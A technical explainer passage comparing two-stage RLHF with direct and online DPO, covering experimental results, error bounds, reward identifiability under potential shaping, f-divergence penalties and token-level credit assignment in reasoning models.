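For the second stage, Swamy and colleagues used online DPO instead of PPO. Online DPO trains on responses from the policy being trained, while ordinary "offline" DPO uses a fixed dataset. For each prompt, they sampled 25 summaries from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom ones as the winning and losing responses in the usual DPO loss. They sampled only once, at the start, whereas some versions of online DPO sample continuously as the policy changes. The offline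 and online runs had the same loss and settings and differed only in their data, except that the online runs also used the policy that generated the samples as the reference policy.

The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference reports how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones, over three training runs:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
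|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model took as many gradient steps as one pass of DPO, and its win rate was about six points higher. Online DPO starting from the DPO policy is fairly compared with two passes of DPO, and at 1.4 billion parameters its win rate was seven points higher. With 600 test prompts, chance alone moves a single win rate by about two points, so the advantage is probably real. It also doesn't seem to come from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, because Swamy and colleagues found that the online step also improved the training objective itself, which is the fit to the human comparisons plus the KL penalty.

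However, this second stage differs slightly from the one in the theorem. An annotator with the rewards in the example picks A over C in about one comparison in eight, but a reward model that has learned those rewards exactly and labels by rank never does. With such one-sided labels, where the policy ends up depends on how long it is trained. The online runs had cleaner labels and more extreme pairs than the offline runs, even though both were based on the same human judgements.

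### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues consider five explanations for the advantage before offering their own. The simplest is that responses from the current policy are more useful to train on. They reply that the labels on these responses are only the reward model's guesses, and that one could in principle use the reward model to compute the optimal policy from the soft Bellman equations without sampling. This shows that sampling isn't logically necessary, but not that it is useless to a network trained for a single pass.

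A second explanation is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy on responses outside the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But they point out that in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap, and that some methods do well without a reference policy.

Perhaps online training is easier to optimise. Extra examples can make a solution easier to find even when they are logically redundant, much as extra digits make a Sudoku easier. In a test of this explanation, the reward model labelled samples on additional prompts, which nearly tripled the online data. The win rate rose from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 per cent for the larger one.

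Swamy and colleagues also asked whether reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so they built a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned 1.4B model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. Offline DPO then won 56.8 per cent of comparisons. Online DPO from the DPO policy won 65.2 per cent, an advantage nearly as large as before, but online DPO from the fine-tuned model won only 58.8 per cent, so its advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both methods were now training on the fine-tuned model's own summaries. The smaller advantage suggests that some of the original one came from which model wrote the responses, which is close to the first explanation they reject.

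The last of the five explanations is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Separate reward models also did better on held-out comparisons between familiar kinds of response, so this explanation does not show why a reward model should be easier to learn.

### Judging may be easier than producing

They argue that for many tasks, judging a response is simpler than producing a good one, a difference they call a generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, learning what counts as success only requires seeing that paths which reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all other paths, while learning a policy directly from comparisons requires evidence about the right direction at every square. Similarly, most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

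The explanation needs a second assumption, because the reward model and the policy here are networks of the same size. Swamy and colleagues assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network could express both. The first stage of RLHF then finds a relatively simple reward that fits the comparisons, and the second finds the optimal policy for it. The two stages therefore search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Fitting the policy directly means searching among all policies, and the same comparisons may not be enough to pick out a good one.

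A further theorem makes this precise for any subset of rewards labelled simple. If the policy class can express the optimal policy for each of these rewards and optimisation is exact, RLHF restricted to them finds all the policies that are optimal for a simple reward and returns the one that best fits the comparisons. In principle a direct method could search the same restricted set of policies, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do this other than learning the reward first. Because the proof works for any subset, it can't show that trained networks favour simple rewards.

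A policy can be harder to learn than its reward, even though the two correspond one to one, because the correspondence is easy to compute in only one direction. Computing a reward from a policy only takes a logarithm, but going the other way means solving a reinforcement learning problem. A policy's first-token probabilities have to reflect every possible continuation, as in the token-level example. DPO has to learn those probabilities from the comparisons, while RLHF can find them after learning the reward, by trying responses and scoring them.

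Swamy and colleagues offer evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. They sampled several summaries from a policy and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. A larger policy gave better results, but a larger reward model made almost no difference. With a 6.9B policy, a 1.4B reward model worked about as well as a 6.9B one. This could happen because the reward is simple, or because 93,000 comparisons were too few for the larger reward model to benefit from its size.

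### Removing the gap

Unlike the other explanations, this one implies that online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4B model.

First, they made generation easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53, which left the policy with hardly any planning to do. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, wrote the reference summaries, and judged the results on 6,000 prompts. The policy trained with DPO won 21.9 per cent of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this to 23.2 per cent. The same extra round had added 9.6 points on ordinary summaries.

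The next experiment made judging harder by replacing the preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary that the model never sees. To judge perfectly by this metric, a model would need to know the reference summary, and then it could write that summary itself. DPO scored 0.354, and a further round of online DPO scored 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was some room for improvement.

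Both results matched the predictions and are the best evidence for this view, but each experiment also changed something else. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the offline pairs were the best and worst of 25 samples from the fine-tuned model, ranked by the true metric. In the main experiment, only online DPO had pairs selected in this way. Online DPO's advantage may therefore have disappeared because offline DPO now had the same kind of data, with more accurate labels. In the two-word experiment, the 25 samples had at most five tokens each and were drawn at a temperature of 0.1, so they may have included very few different summaries for the reward model to rank. An experiment that kept the selection of pairs constant and varied only how hard the summaries are to produce would be more convincing.

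With unlimited comparisons, a direct fit should catch up, because the data would determine the right policy everywhere. When Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, the advantage of online DPO stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points (in the 2025 version of the paper). They infer that closing the gap on summarisation would need far more comparisons than they had. That is possible, but nobody has yet seen the predicted convergence.

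### Counting dimensions

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, make a similar case with error bounds for a much simpler model. Their rewards are weighted sums of d_R features of the prompt and response. Their policies give each response a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of d_P features. Only the weights are learned. They assume finitely many prompts and responses, annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model, and exact optimisation. They also assume that the reward class contains the true reward, the policy class contains the reference policy, and the policy features are rich enough to reproduce any reward.

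They measure error as the shortfall in true expected reward compared with the best possible policy. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the part of the error that comes from limited data is

√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

The bounds also grow when the comparisons test some combinations of features poorly. Both methods have a further error of about β times the divergence between the best policy and the reference policy, because the penalty keeps the learned policy close to the reference. RLHF can nearly remove this term by making β very small after the reward has been learned. In DPO, a very small β would inflate the other error term, which has β in its denominator. The best compromise for DPO is a β near √(d_P/n), which gives an error of order √(d_P/n).

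Suppose the reward has 100 features, the policy has 10,000, and there are a million comparisons. The formulas give 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO with the best β. DPO would need 100 million comparisons to reach 0.01. The omitted constants could change each of these numbers, so the ratio is more useful. If the policy has 100 times as many dimensions as the reward, DPO needs about 100 times as much data.

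Nika and colleagues also argue that with equal dimensions and a fixed β, RLHF does better on small samples and DPO on large ones, but this conclusion seems less secure. With 100 dimensions and β = 0.1, their bounds for the two methods cross at 10,000 comparisons. But suppose the reward and the policy use the same features. DPO's implicit reward is then also a weighted sum of those features, apart from a constant for each prompt, and both methods choose the weights with the same loss. Unless the limits on the size of the weights interfere, both methods arrive at the same policy at every sample size, so the crossing must come from the bounds rather than from a difference in performance.

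The comparison of dimensions still holds despite this objection, because DPO does search a larger class when the policy has extra features. Nika and colleagues expect the difference to matter more when a policy makes a sequence of decisions, since a simple reward can still require a complicated policy. They extend their bounds to sequences in which each action has a predictable result, as adding a token to a text does. But nobody knows how to count the relevant dimensions of a large neural network, and Nika and colleagues leave large-scale experiments to later work.

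### Scoring new responses

Another argument for a separate reward model is practical and doesn't depend on simplicity. Offline DPO learns only from recorded pairs of responses, often written by other models. As training changes the policy, its responses may resemble the recorded ones less. A reward model can score these new responses, including responses to prompts that no annotator has seen. It also indicates how much better one response is than another, whereas DPO, as Lambert points out, treats narrow and clear preferences alike.

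The experiments by Swamy and colleagues support the part about new responses. The reward model improved the 1.4B DPO policy by almost ten points, although both were trained on the same comparisons. The evidence for additional prompts is much weaker, since nearly tripling their number added only about half a point. The extra prompts were also Reddit posts, so they may have offered little new. Prompts of a different kind might help more, but the reward model's scores would also be less reliable on them.

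### Errors that training can exploit

Learning a reward first also has drawbacks. The second stage can add its own errors to those of the reward model. Worse, it optimizes for high scores, and a response can score highly because the reward model is wrong about it.

Suppose that in the three-response example the reward model mistakenly gives B a score of 3 instead of 1. As β falls, the optimal policy for these scores changes as follows:

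| Policy | A | B | C | Expected score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.300 | 0.700 |
| β = 3 | 0.293 | 0.478 | 0.228 | 1.892 | 0.935 |
| β = 1 | 0.062 | 0.753 | 0.185 | 2.628 | 1.122 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 3.000 | 1.000 |

The score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks and then declines, because the policy moves from C to the overrated B. With correct scores, the policy at β = 0.1 would have a true reward of 2. DPO would reach the same policies at the same values of β if the comparisons overrated B in the same way. But RLHF keeps generating new responses and rewarding those with high scores, so it has more chances to find overrated ones.

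Nika and colleagues also identify a case that favours DPO. A simple reward model learns quickly, but it can't fully match a more complex true reward. Suppose even the best weighted sum of the reward features differs from the true reward by up to 0.05 on some response. The bound for RLHF then includes an extra 0.1 that no amount of data removes. For DPO, the extra term is at most proportional to β, so it disappears if β shrinks as the dataset grows.

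A developer can also score new responses without a separate reward model, by sampling from a DPO policy and scoring each sample by its implicit reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring samples then form a new preference pair. Swamy and colleagues found that picking the best of several samples by this score improved on the DPO policy's ordinary output, although a separate reward model ranked the samples considerably better. The choice between offline and online data is therefore partly independent of the choice between an explicit and an implicit reward. Online DPO can take its labels from either kind of reward, or from new human judgements, which would add information that neither reward contains.

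### Current practice

Published training recipes often combine the two routes. Swamy and colleagues cite the Llama 3 report as an example of two-stage training, while Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct among DPO models. Both descriptions can be right, since a developer can use a reward model to select training data and then fit the policy with DPO. According to Lambert, the preference data for Tülu 3 in late 2024 mixed responses from the model in training with responses from other models. The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, both released in 2025, also prepared data for direct methods, but took the winning responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the losing ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. They reasoned that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that responses must come from the current policy.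 Lambert judges that DPO and its variants perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning but remain in wide use because they are simple, and that the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm. He expects developers to return to reinforcement learning for preferences now that they train reasoning models mainly that way. But the success of reasoning models supports learning a reward from comparisons only indirectly, because their rewards often come from checking whether an answer is correct.

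## What equivalent rewards guarantee for other policies and other uses

Besides training a single policy, developers may use a fitted reward to compare finished policies, filter a dataset, or choose among samples, or they may apply it to a new starting model. Preference comparisons don't determine a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt, so two developers with the same data can end up with different rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test of whether such differences matter. The data are good enough for a use if all the rewards that fit them equally well lead to the same result in that use.

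### Comparing policies

Adding f(x) to a reward does not change how it ranks policies. For a given prompt,

Σ_y π(y|x) [r(x,y) + f(x)] = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) + f(x),

because the policy's probabilities add to one. After averaging over prompts, every policy's expected reward has changed by the same amount, the average of f. In the three-response example with β = 1, the implicit reward of π* is the annotator's reward minus log Z, or 1.027, and so is its average under any policy:

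| Policy | Expected reward | Expected implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.700 | −0.327 |
| π* | 1.350 | 0.323 |
| Always C | 2.000 | 0.973 |

In both columns, the same policy is better, and by the same amount. The proof assumes nothing about where the policies came from, so it holds within any policy class, however limited. It also holds if the developer subtracts a penalty that depends only on the policy, such as a KL or length penalty, because the penalty is the same under both rewards.

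However, this guarantee holds only if the policy does not influence which prompts it receives. In a conversation it does, because each response becomes part of the next prompt. Suppose that curt answers tend to provoke angry follow-up messages, and that f adds 5 to the reward of every possible reply to an angry message. Comparing two replies to the same message would not reveal this addition, but the new reward would favour policies that make users angry.

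DPO also may not find the best policy a limited network can express. The guarantee is that equivalent rewards rank the policies in any given set the same way. If the network cannot express π*, the implicit reward of the policy it learns is not equivalent to the annotator's reward, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Even with the exact reward available, the policy with the lowest DPO loss in a limited class need not be the one with the highest penalised reward, because the loss measures the fit to recorded choices.

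Multiplying the reward by a positive constant also preserves the ranking of policies by expected reward, but it can change the ranking when the objective includes a penalty. With the rewards (0, 1, 2) and β = 1, the reference policy has an objective value of 0.7, and a policy that always answers C has 0.391. Doubling the rewards to (0, 2, 4) changes these values to 1.4 and 2.391, which reverses the order. The annotator's choice probabilities determine the scale of the reward, so comparisons are enough for the penalised objective too.

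### Changing β

A developer who has trained a policy at one β can work out the optimal policy at another, β', without new comparisons. Putting the implicit reward into the closed form gives

π'(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(β/β').

The unknown term f(x) cancels here too. In the example, going from β = 1 to β' = 0.5 squares each ratio and gives (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), the same policy that training at β = 0.5 would produce. Going to β' = 2 takes the square root of each ratio and gives (0.325, 0.322, 0.353).

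The formula applies to whole responses, and the partition function again makes it hard to sample from. An approximation that is easy to use during generation is to apply the same exponent to each next-token probability and rescale. In the version of the example where A is the token u, B is v followed by b, and C is v followed by c, this gives (0.045, 0.161, 0.794) at β' = 0.5, which is close but not exact. The best policy at β' = 0.5 chooses better after v, which raises the soft value of v from 1.523 to 1.634, but the approximation still uses the old value.

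A smaller β' also magnifies errors in the reward, whether the reward model is implicit or explicit. If the reward of C is too high by 0.5, the odds of C against the other responses are too high by a factor of 1.65 at β' = 1 and by a factor of 148 at β' = 0.1.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

An implicit reward is unsuitable for keeping only the prompts that a model answers well, or for finding those it answers badly, because the reward's level depends on how good the reference policy already was.

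Suppose a second prompt has the same three rewards, but the reference policy is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so it already produces C half the time. With β = 1, Z is 4.710 and log Z is 1.550. The implicit reward of C is therefore 2 − 1.550 = 0.45, compared with 0.97 for the first prompt, although the annotator values the two responses equally. On a third prompt with the same rewards and the reference policy (0.9, 0.09, 0.01), B has an implicit reward of 0.80. A filter that kept the highest scores would rank this mediocre answer above the best answer to the second prompt.

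An explicit reward model isn't guaranteed to give comparable scores across prompts either, because it learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Setting the average reward for each prompt to zero, a convention Rafailov and colleagues describe, does not help. With the average taken over the reference policy's responses, C scores 1.3 on the first prompt and 0.7 on the second. If a reward model does give sensible scores across prompts, this must come from the way its network generalises.

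Extra information can determine the level. Suppose the developer knows that A, perhaps a refusal to answer, is worth the same on every prompt. Subtracting A's implicit reward from that of every response to the same prompt then gives 0, 1 and 2 on all three prompts. Annotators could also compare responses across prompts, though they may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good recipe.

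### Changing the reference policy

The implicit reward is computed from the ratio of two policies, and both must be the ones that DPO used. Replacing π_ref with another policy π_new in the denominator changes the reward by β log(π_ref(y|x)/π_new(y|x)), which varies with the response, so the new reward is generally not equivalent to the original.

Dividing π* = (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) by (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) shrinks the gap between C and A from 2 to 0.167 and lowers the predicted probability that the annotator prefers C to A from 88 to 54 per cent. With (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) in the denominator, A scores highest and C lowest. Leaving out the reference policy and scoring by log π* gives a gap of 1.08. This could easily happen with a downloaded model if its developers did not release the version from before preference training.

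A developer can still apply the reward to a new starting model by keeping the original ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The optimal policy for the new model is proportional to π_new(y|x) (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^(β/β'). With π_new = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and β and β' both equal to 1, this gives (0.042, 0.173, 0.784), the same result as an explicit reward model with the scores 0, 1 and 2. The developer needs three models, π_new, π and π_ref, whereas with an explicit reward model they would need only that model and π_new.

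### Other penalties

The logarithm in the implicit reward comes from the KL penalty, so a different penalty requires a different formula. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derive it for a family of penalties called f-divergences. Each of them has the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Maximising expected reward minus β D_f, subject to the probabilities adding to one, gives the following condition for every response that the optimal policy can produce:

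r(x,y) = β f'(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x).

Here f' is the derivative of f, and λ(x) is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that enforces the constraint. It is the same for all responses to the prompt, so it cancels from comparisons as β log Z(x) does. Wang and colleagues put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model to get f-DPO, which has a version of DPO for each penalty.

The usual penalty has f'(u) = log u + 1, which gives the ordinary implicit reward. It is called reverse KL because it averages over the trained policy's responses, while forward KL averages over the reference policy's. The table gives the rewards that would make the same policy, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), optimal under three penalties, with β = 1 and the reward of A set to zero in each row.

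| Penalty | f'(u) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | 0 | 1.77 | 2.42 |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | 0 | 0.63 | 1.01 |

These rewards are not equivalent, even after rescaling, because the ratio between their gaps differs. So a policy determines a reward only once the penalty is specified. Conversely, the annotator's rewards 0, 1 and 2 lead to the policy (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) under forward KL, which gives both the worst and the best response more probability than the policy under reverse KL does.

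For some penalties, the reward cannot be recovered from the policy. The theorem of Wang and colleagues requires that f' be undefined at zero, as it is for the three penalties in the table. The chi-squared penalty, with f'(u) = 2(u − 1), fails this condition. At β = 0.25, its optimal policy in the example is (0, 0.36, 0.64), and any reward for A below 0.4 produces the same policy, so nobody could tell from the policy whether the annotator found A slightly disappointing or dangerous.

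Changing the penalty, as f-DPO does, is different from changing only the loss that measures the fit to the comparisons. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) points out that f-DPO's optimal policy varies with f, whereas every loss in the paper's own family keeps DPO's optimal policy. With those losses, the ordinary log-ratio is still the right formula for the reward.

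### Choosing the best response

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n responses, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding f(x), or making any other change that preserves the order within each prompt, has no effect. In the example, best-of-4 sampling from the reference policy returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.063, 0.347 and 0.590, whether the rewards are (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 4) or (0, 1, 100). A procedure that always returns the best of all possible responses depends only on which response scores highest.

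Scoring samples by implicit reward differs from greedy decoding, in which a model always produces its most probable next token. Greedy decoding depends on the policy's probabilities, not on its implicit rewards. At β = 3, A is still the most probable response under the example's optimal policy, but C has the highest implicit reward. The two methods can therefore select different responses.

The order of the responses by reward is not enough to compare policies that randomize between responses. Suppose one policy always answers B and another answers A or C with equal probability. If the rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1.5, the first policy has the higher expected reward, 1 compared with 0.75. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, the second policy has the higher expected reward, 1.5 compared with 1, although the order of the responses is the same.

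### Rewards for sequences of decisions

Many uses of preferences involve a sequence of decisions, such as moving a robot or holding a conversation. In the setting that Skalse and colleagues study, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s', which may depend on chance, and receives a reward R(s,a,s'). The agent's return is the sum of these rewards, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γ^t, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1.

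Here two rewards can differ by much more than a constant for each starting point and still agree about every policy. Potential shaping is a standard way to construct such rewards. It uses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward by

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The agent gains a bonus when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. Along a trajectory that starts in s₀, the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The intermediate terms cancel, and the discount makes the last term vanish on a long trajectory, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's expected return changes by this same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. If the starting state is a prompt, −Φ(s₀) corresponds to f(x).

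When an action has several possible outcomes, their rewards can also change without consequence as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both states gives the same expected reward as 0 in one and 2 in the other. Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves these expectations S'-redistribution. It includes arbitrary changes to the reward for outcomes that never occur.

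They then work out what different kinds of data leave undetermined, assuming unlimited data and a known environment with finitely many states and actions:

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| A Boltzmann policy | Potential shaping and S'-redistribution |
| The set of optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach |
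| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |

The result covers two definitions of a Boltzmann policy. In one, the agent accounts for the randomness of its later choices, as in the soft Bellman equations. In the other, it chooses each action as though it would act optimally afterwards. Both definitions leave the same things about the reward undetermined, and neither includes a reference policy.

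An optimal policy reveals much less about the reward, because it shows which action is best in each state but little about how bad the others are. In the three-response example, always answering C is optimal for the rewards (0, 1, 2) and also for (−50, 1.9, 2). But these two rewards can differ on whether a policy that always answers B is better than one that mixes A and C.

Comparisons of fragments are the most informative data in the table because they include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero. These comparisons determine the absolute level of the reward. The result for whole trajectories also assumes that annotators compare trajectories with different starting points, so the potential must be the same at every starting point. Preference datasets for language models usually pair responses to the same prompt, so the potential can differ between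 prompts, and scores for different prompts are not comparable.

As with single responses, the noise in these comparisons is useful because it depends on how far apart two trajectories are in value. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons determine the reward less well and can be too little to find an optimal policy when actions have uncertain results. For example, the order of outcomes A, B and C does not determine whether B is better than a mixture of A and C. Noise has this advantage only if it has exactly the assumed form and there are enough repetitions to measure each choice probability.

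### Moving to another environment

Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues examine are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the data were collected, but a reward learned there may fail in another environment. Suppose an agent can press a left button, which leads to a prize nine times in ten, or a right button, which leads to it one time in ten. The true reward is 1 for getting the prize. Another reward gives 0.9 for pressing the left button and 0.1 for pressing the right one, whether or not the agent gets the prize. Both rewards give each action the same expected value, so they have the same Boltzmann policy. If the buttons' probabilities are swapped, the right button becomes the better choice under the true reward, but an agent maximising the other reward would still press the left one.

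Two rewards that fit the same policy can have very different expected values after a small change in the environment. A reward of −99 for getting the prize after pressing left and 900 for missing it also has an expected value of 0.9, so it too fits the policy. If the chance of the prize rises from 90 to 91 per cent, the true expected reward rises to 0.91, but the expected value of this other reward falls to −9.09. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the two environments differ, one can choose any expected values for the actions in the new environment and find a reward that produces them and still fits the original policy. The proof relies on rewards that can depend on the outcome of an action.

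Potential shaping does not cause this problem, because it preserves the ranking of policies under any dynamics as long as the discount stays the same. The ambiguity behind it comes from looking only at the agent's actions. Comparisons of trajectories can resolve the ambiguity, because the annotator sees whether the agent got the prize. If the agent presses left in two trajectories but gets the prize only in the first, an annotator who cares about the prize picks the first 73 per cent of the time, while one who cares about the button is indifferent. Fitting a reward model to such comparisons can therefore distinguish the two preferences, and the model's scores remain valid after the wires are swapped.

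An implicit reward cannot represent this difference. It adds up log-ratios for the agent's actions, and both trajectories contain the same action, so it gives them the same score and predicts an even split, however many comparisons there are. The correspondence between policies and rewards that DPO relies on assumes that the policy controls everything in the trajectory. This is true when a language model writes a single response, because adding a token to a text has only one result, but not when part of the transcript comes from a user, a search engine or another program. In those settings, a separate reward model can express preferences that a policy's log-ratios cannot, which is a stronger reason to use one than any difference in how easily the two models learn.

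### Reading a reward from a policy under wrong assumptions

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when the policy did not arise the way the observer assumes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and computing an implicit reward from a policy that somebody else trained is similar.

Skalse and Abate start from the result that two rewards rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Assuming the wrong temperature therefore doesn't change the ranking by expected reward. If a developer trained a policy at β = 1 and an observer assumes β = 2, the observer's reward is twice as large. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer assumes a Boltzmann policy, any other departure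 from that assumption can lead to a reward that ranks some policies incorrectly.

The temperature must also be the same in every state. If training went further on some prompts than on others, the inferred reward could be correct on one prompt and three times too large on another. Suppose a change to the policy gains 1 in true reward on the first prompt and loses 0.5 on the second. If the prompts are equally common, the change is an improvement, but under the inferred reward it gains 1 and loses 1.5, which is a net loss. A partly trained language model could easily have this problem, because it may not approach its optimum at the same rate on every prompt.

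A weaker condition is enough for an observer who only wants to know which actions are optimal. For a Boltzmann policy that treats its later choices as optimal, every action must have nonzero probability and the best actions must have the highest. This result also has no reference policy, so it does not cover a policy like the one at β = 3, whose most probable response is the worst one.

Errors about the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, designed so that when the difference is small, optimising one reward loses little under the other. If the observer has the dynamics or the discount even slightly wrong, the difference cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. An error in the discount has this effect because potential shaping no longer cancels. Suppose shaping with γ = 0.9 gives one state a potential of 1,000 and all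 others 0, and the observer uses the resulting reward with γ = 0.95. A policy that enters this state at the first step and leaves at the next gains 900 and then loses 950 after discounting, a net loss of 50 that is not in the original reward.

A similar result holds for small errors in the observed policy. The rewards (0, 0.001, 0.002) and (0.002, 0.001, 0) rank policies in opposite orders, but their Boltzmann policies at β = 1 differ by less than 0.001 in every probability. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof concerns rewards close to zero, which may be rare, and suggest that requiring a minimum reward size could rule them out.

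These worst-case results all show that some reward consistent with the data is badly wrong, but not that a neural network would learn it. A network would probably not learn −99 for a prize and 900 for missing it when a reward of 1 fits equally well. But that protection comes from the network's bias toward simple functions, which the theorems don't cover, so Skalse and Abate reasonably recommend testing learned rewards before relying on them.

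### Credit for individual tokens

Annotators usually judge complete responses, so their choices do not determine how much each token contributed. In the token version of the example, suppose v has a reward of t, b has 1 − t, and c has 2 − t. The totals for B and C are then 1 and 2 for every value of t, so no comparison of complete responses can reveal t. Changing t is another case of potential shaping, where the state is the text written so far, there is no discount, and the potential is zero at the end of the response.

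At β = 1, the log-ratios of the optimal policy give 0.496 to v and 0.477 to c. They correspond to one of these possibilities, but we can't tell from them whether the annotator liked v itself.

Even these scores require a policy that fits the reward of every response. Suppose that the dataset compares only A and C. The comparisons then fix the difference between the log-ratios of A and C at 2, but many policies satisfy this:

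| Probability of v | Probability of c after v | Credit for v | Credit for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.747 | almost 1 | 0.402 | 0.916 |
| 0.821 | 0.644 | 0.496 | 0.477 |
| 0.881 | 0.4 | 0.566 | 0 |
| 0.967 | 0.1 | 0.660 | −1.386 |

All four policies predict the recorded choices equally well. One gives most of the credit to c, and another gives c a large negative score even though c completes the best response.

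Potential shaping preserves the optimum, so the division of credit doesn't affect a policy trained to the exact optimum. It does matter when someone uses the individual scores, for example to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or to update a policy from one token's score without considering what follows.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, study this problem in reasoning models. Earlier researchers had trained implicit rewards on labels that recorded only whether a final answer was correct, then used the partial sums of the log-ratios to judge the steps. Gao and colleagues argue that training constrains only the full sum, so the partial sums may reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany correct answers. Their remedy is to train the score at every prefix. For the first t tokens, they take the average

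v̄(t) = (β/t) Σ_{i≤t} log(π(y_i|s_i)/π_ref(y_i|s_i)),

where s_i is the prompt and the text before token i. They then train this average to be high at every point in a solution that ends correctly and low at every point in one that does not.

The label records whether the model reached a correct answer when it continued from a given prefix. It does not show whether each step is correct, because a solution can contain correct steps and still end in a wrong answer. Across many solutions with the same prefix, the fraction that succeed estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from there. Gao and colleagues note that their loss also includes a margin between good and bad solutions and uses balanced data, so the score separates promising prefixes from unpromising ones but is not a calibrated probability.

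Using Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, they compared the method with a reward trained with DPO and an implicit reward trained only on final outcomes. They tested individual steps on ProcessBench, where a model must locate errors in mathematical solutions. They report the results as an F1 score, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms. They used best-of-n accuracy to test the ranking of complete solutions.

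| Training of the implicit reward | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-n accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| Final outcome only | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Every prefix | 39.1 | 28.1 |

Training on every prefix improved the location of errors by at least 11 points but the ranking of complete solutions by only 2 or 3. We would expect this if the older methods had learned reasonable totals and divided them badly. The comparison doesn't isolate that explanation, because ProcessBench solutions have a different format from those in training, and the new method may work better on unfamiliar formats. An F1 score of 39 also means that many errors go undetected.

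The new scores also helped in reinforcement learning, where average accuracy over eight attempts was 16.3 per cent with the prefix-trained reward and 14.0 per cent with the DPO-trained one. Gao and colleagues then used the rewards to update other probable next tokens as well as the ones the model had sampled, which raised accuracy to 16.7 per cent. These extra updates brought only limited gains when the implicit rewards were unreliable.

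Gao and colleagues' method still does not train token-level credit directly. The training loss applies to the average v̄(t), but a token's credit is the change in the sum, t v̄(t) − (t − 1) v̄(t − 1). If the average stays at 0.5 when a token is added, that token receives a credit of 0.5 even though success has become no more likely. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this change is not a difference between two probabilities of success, and they still use the final outcome to update the sampled tokens.

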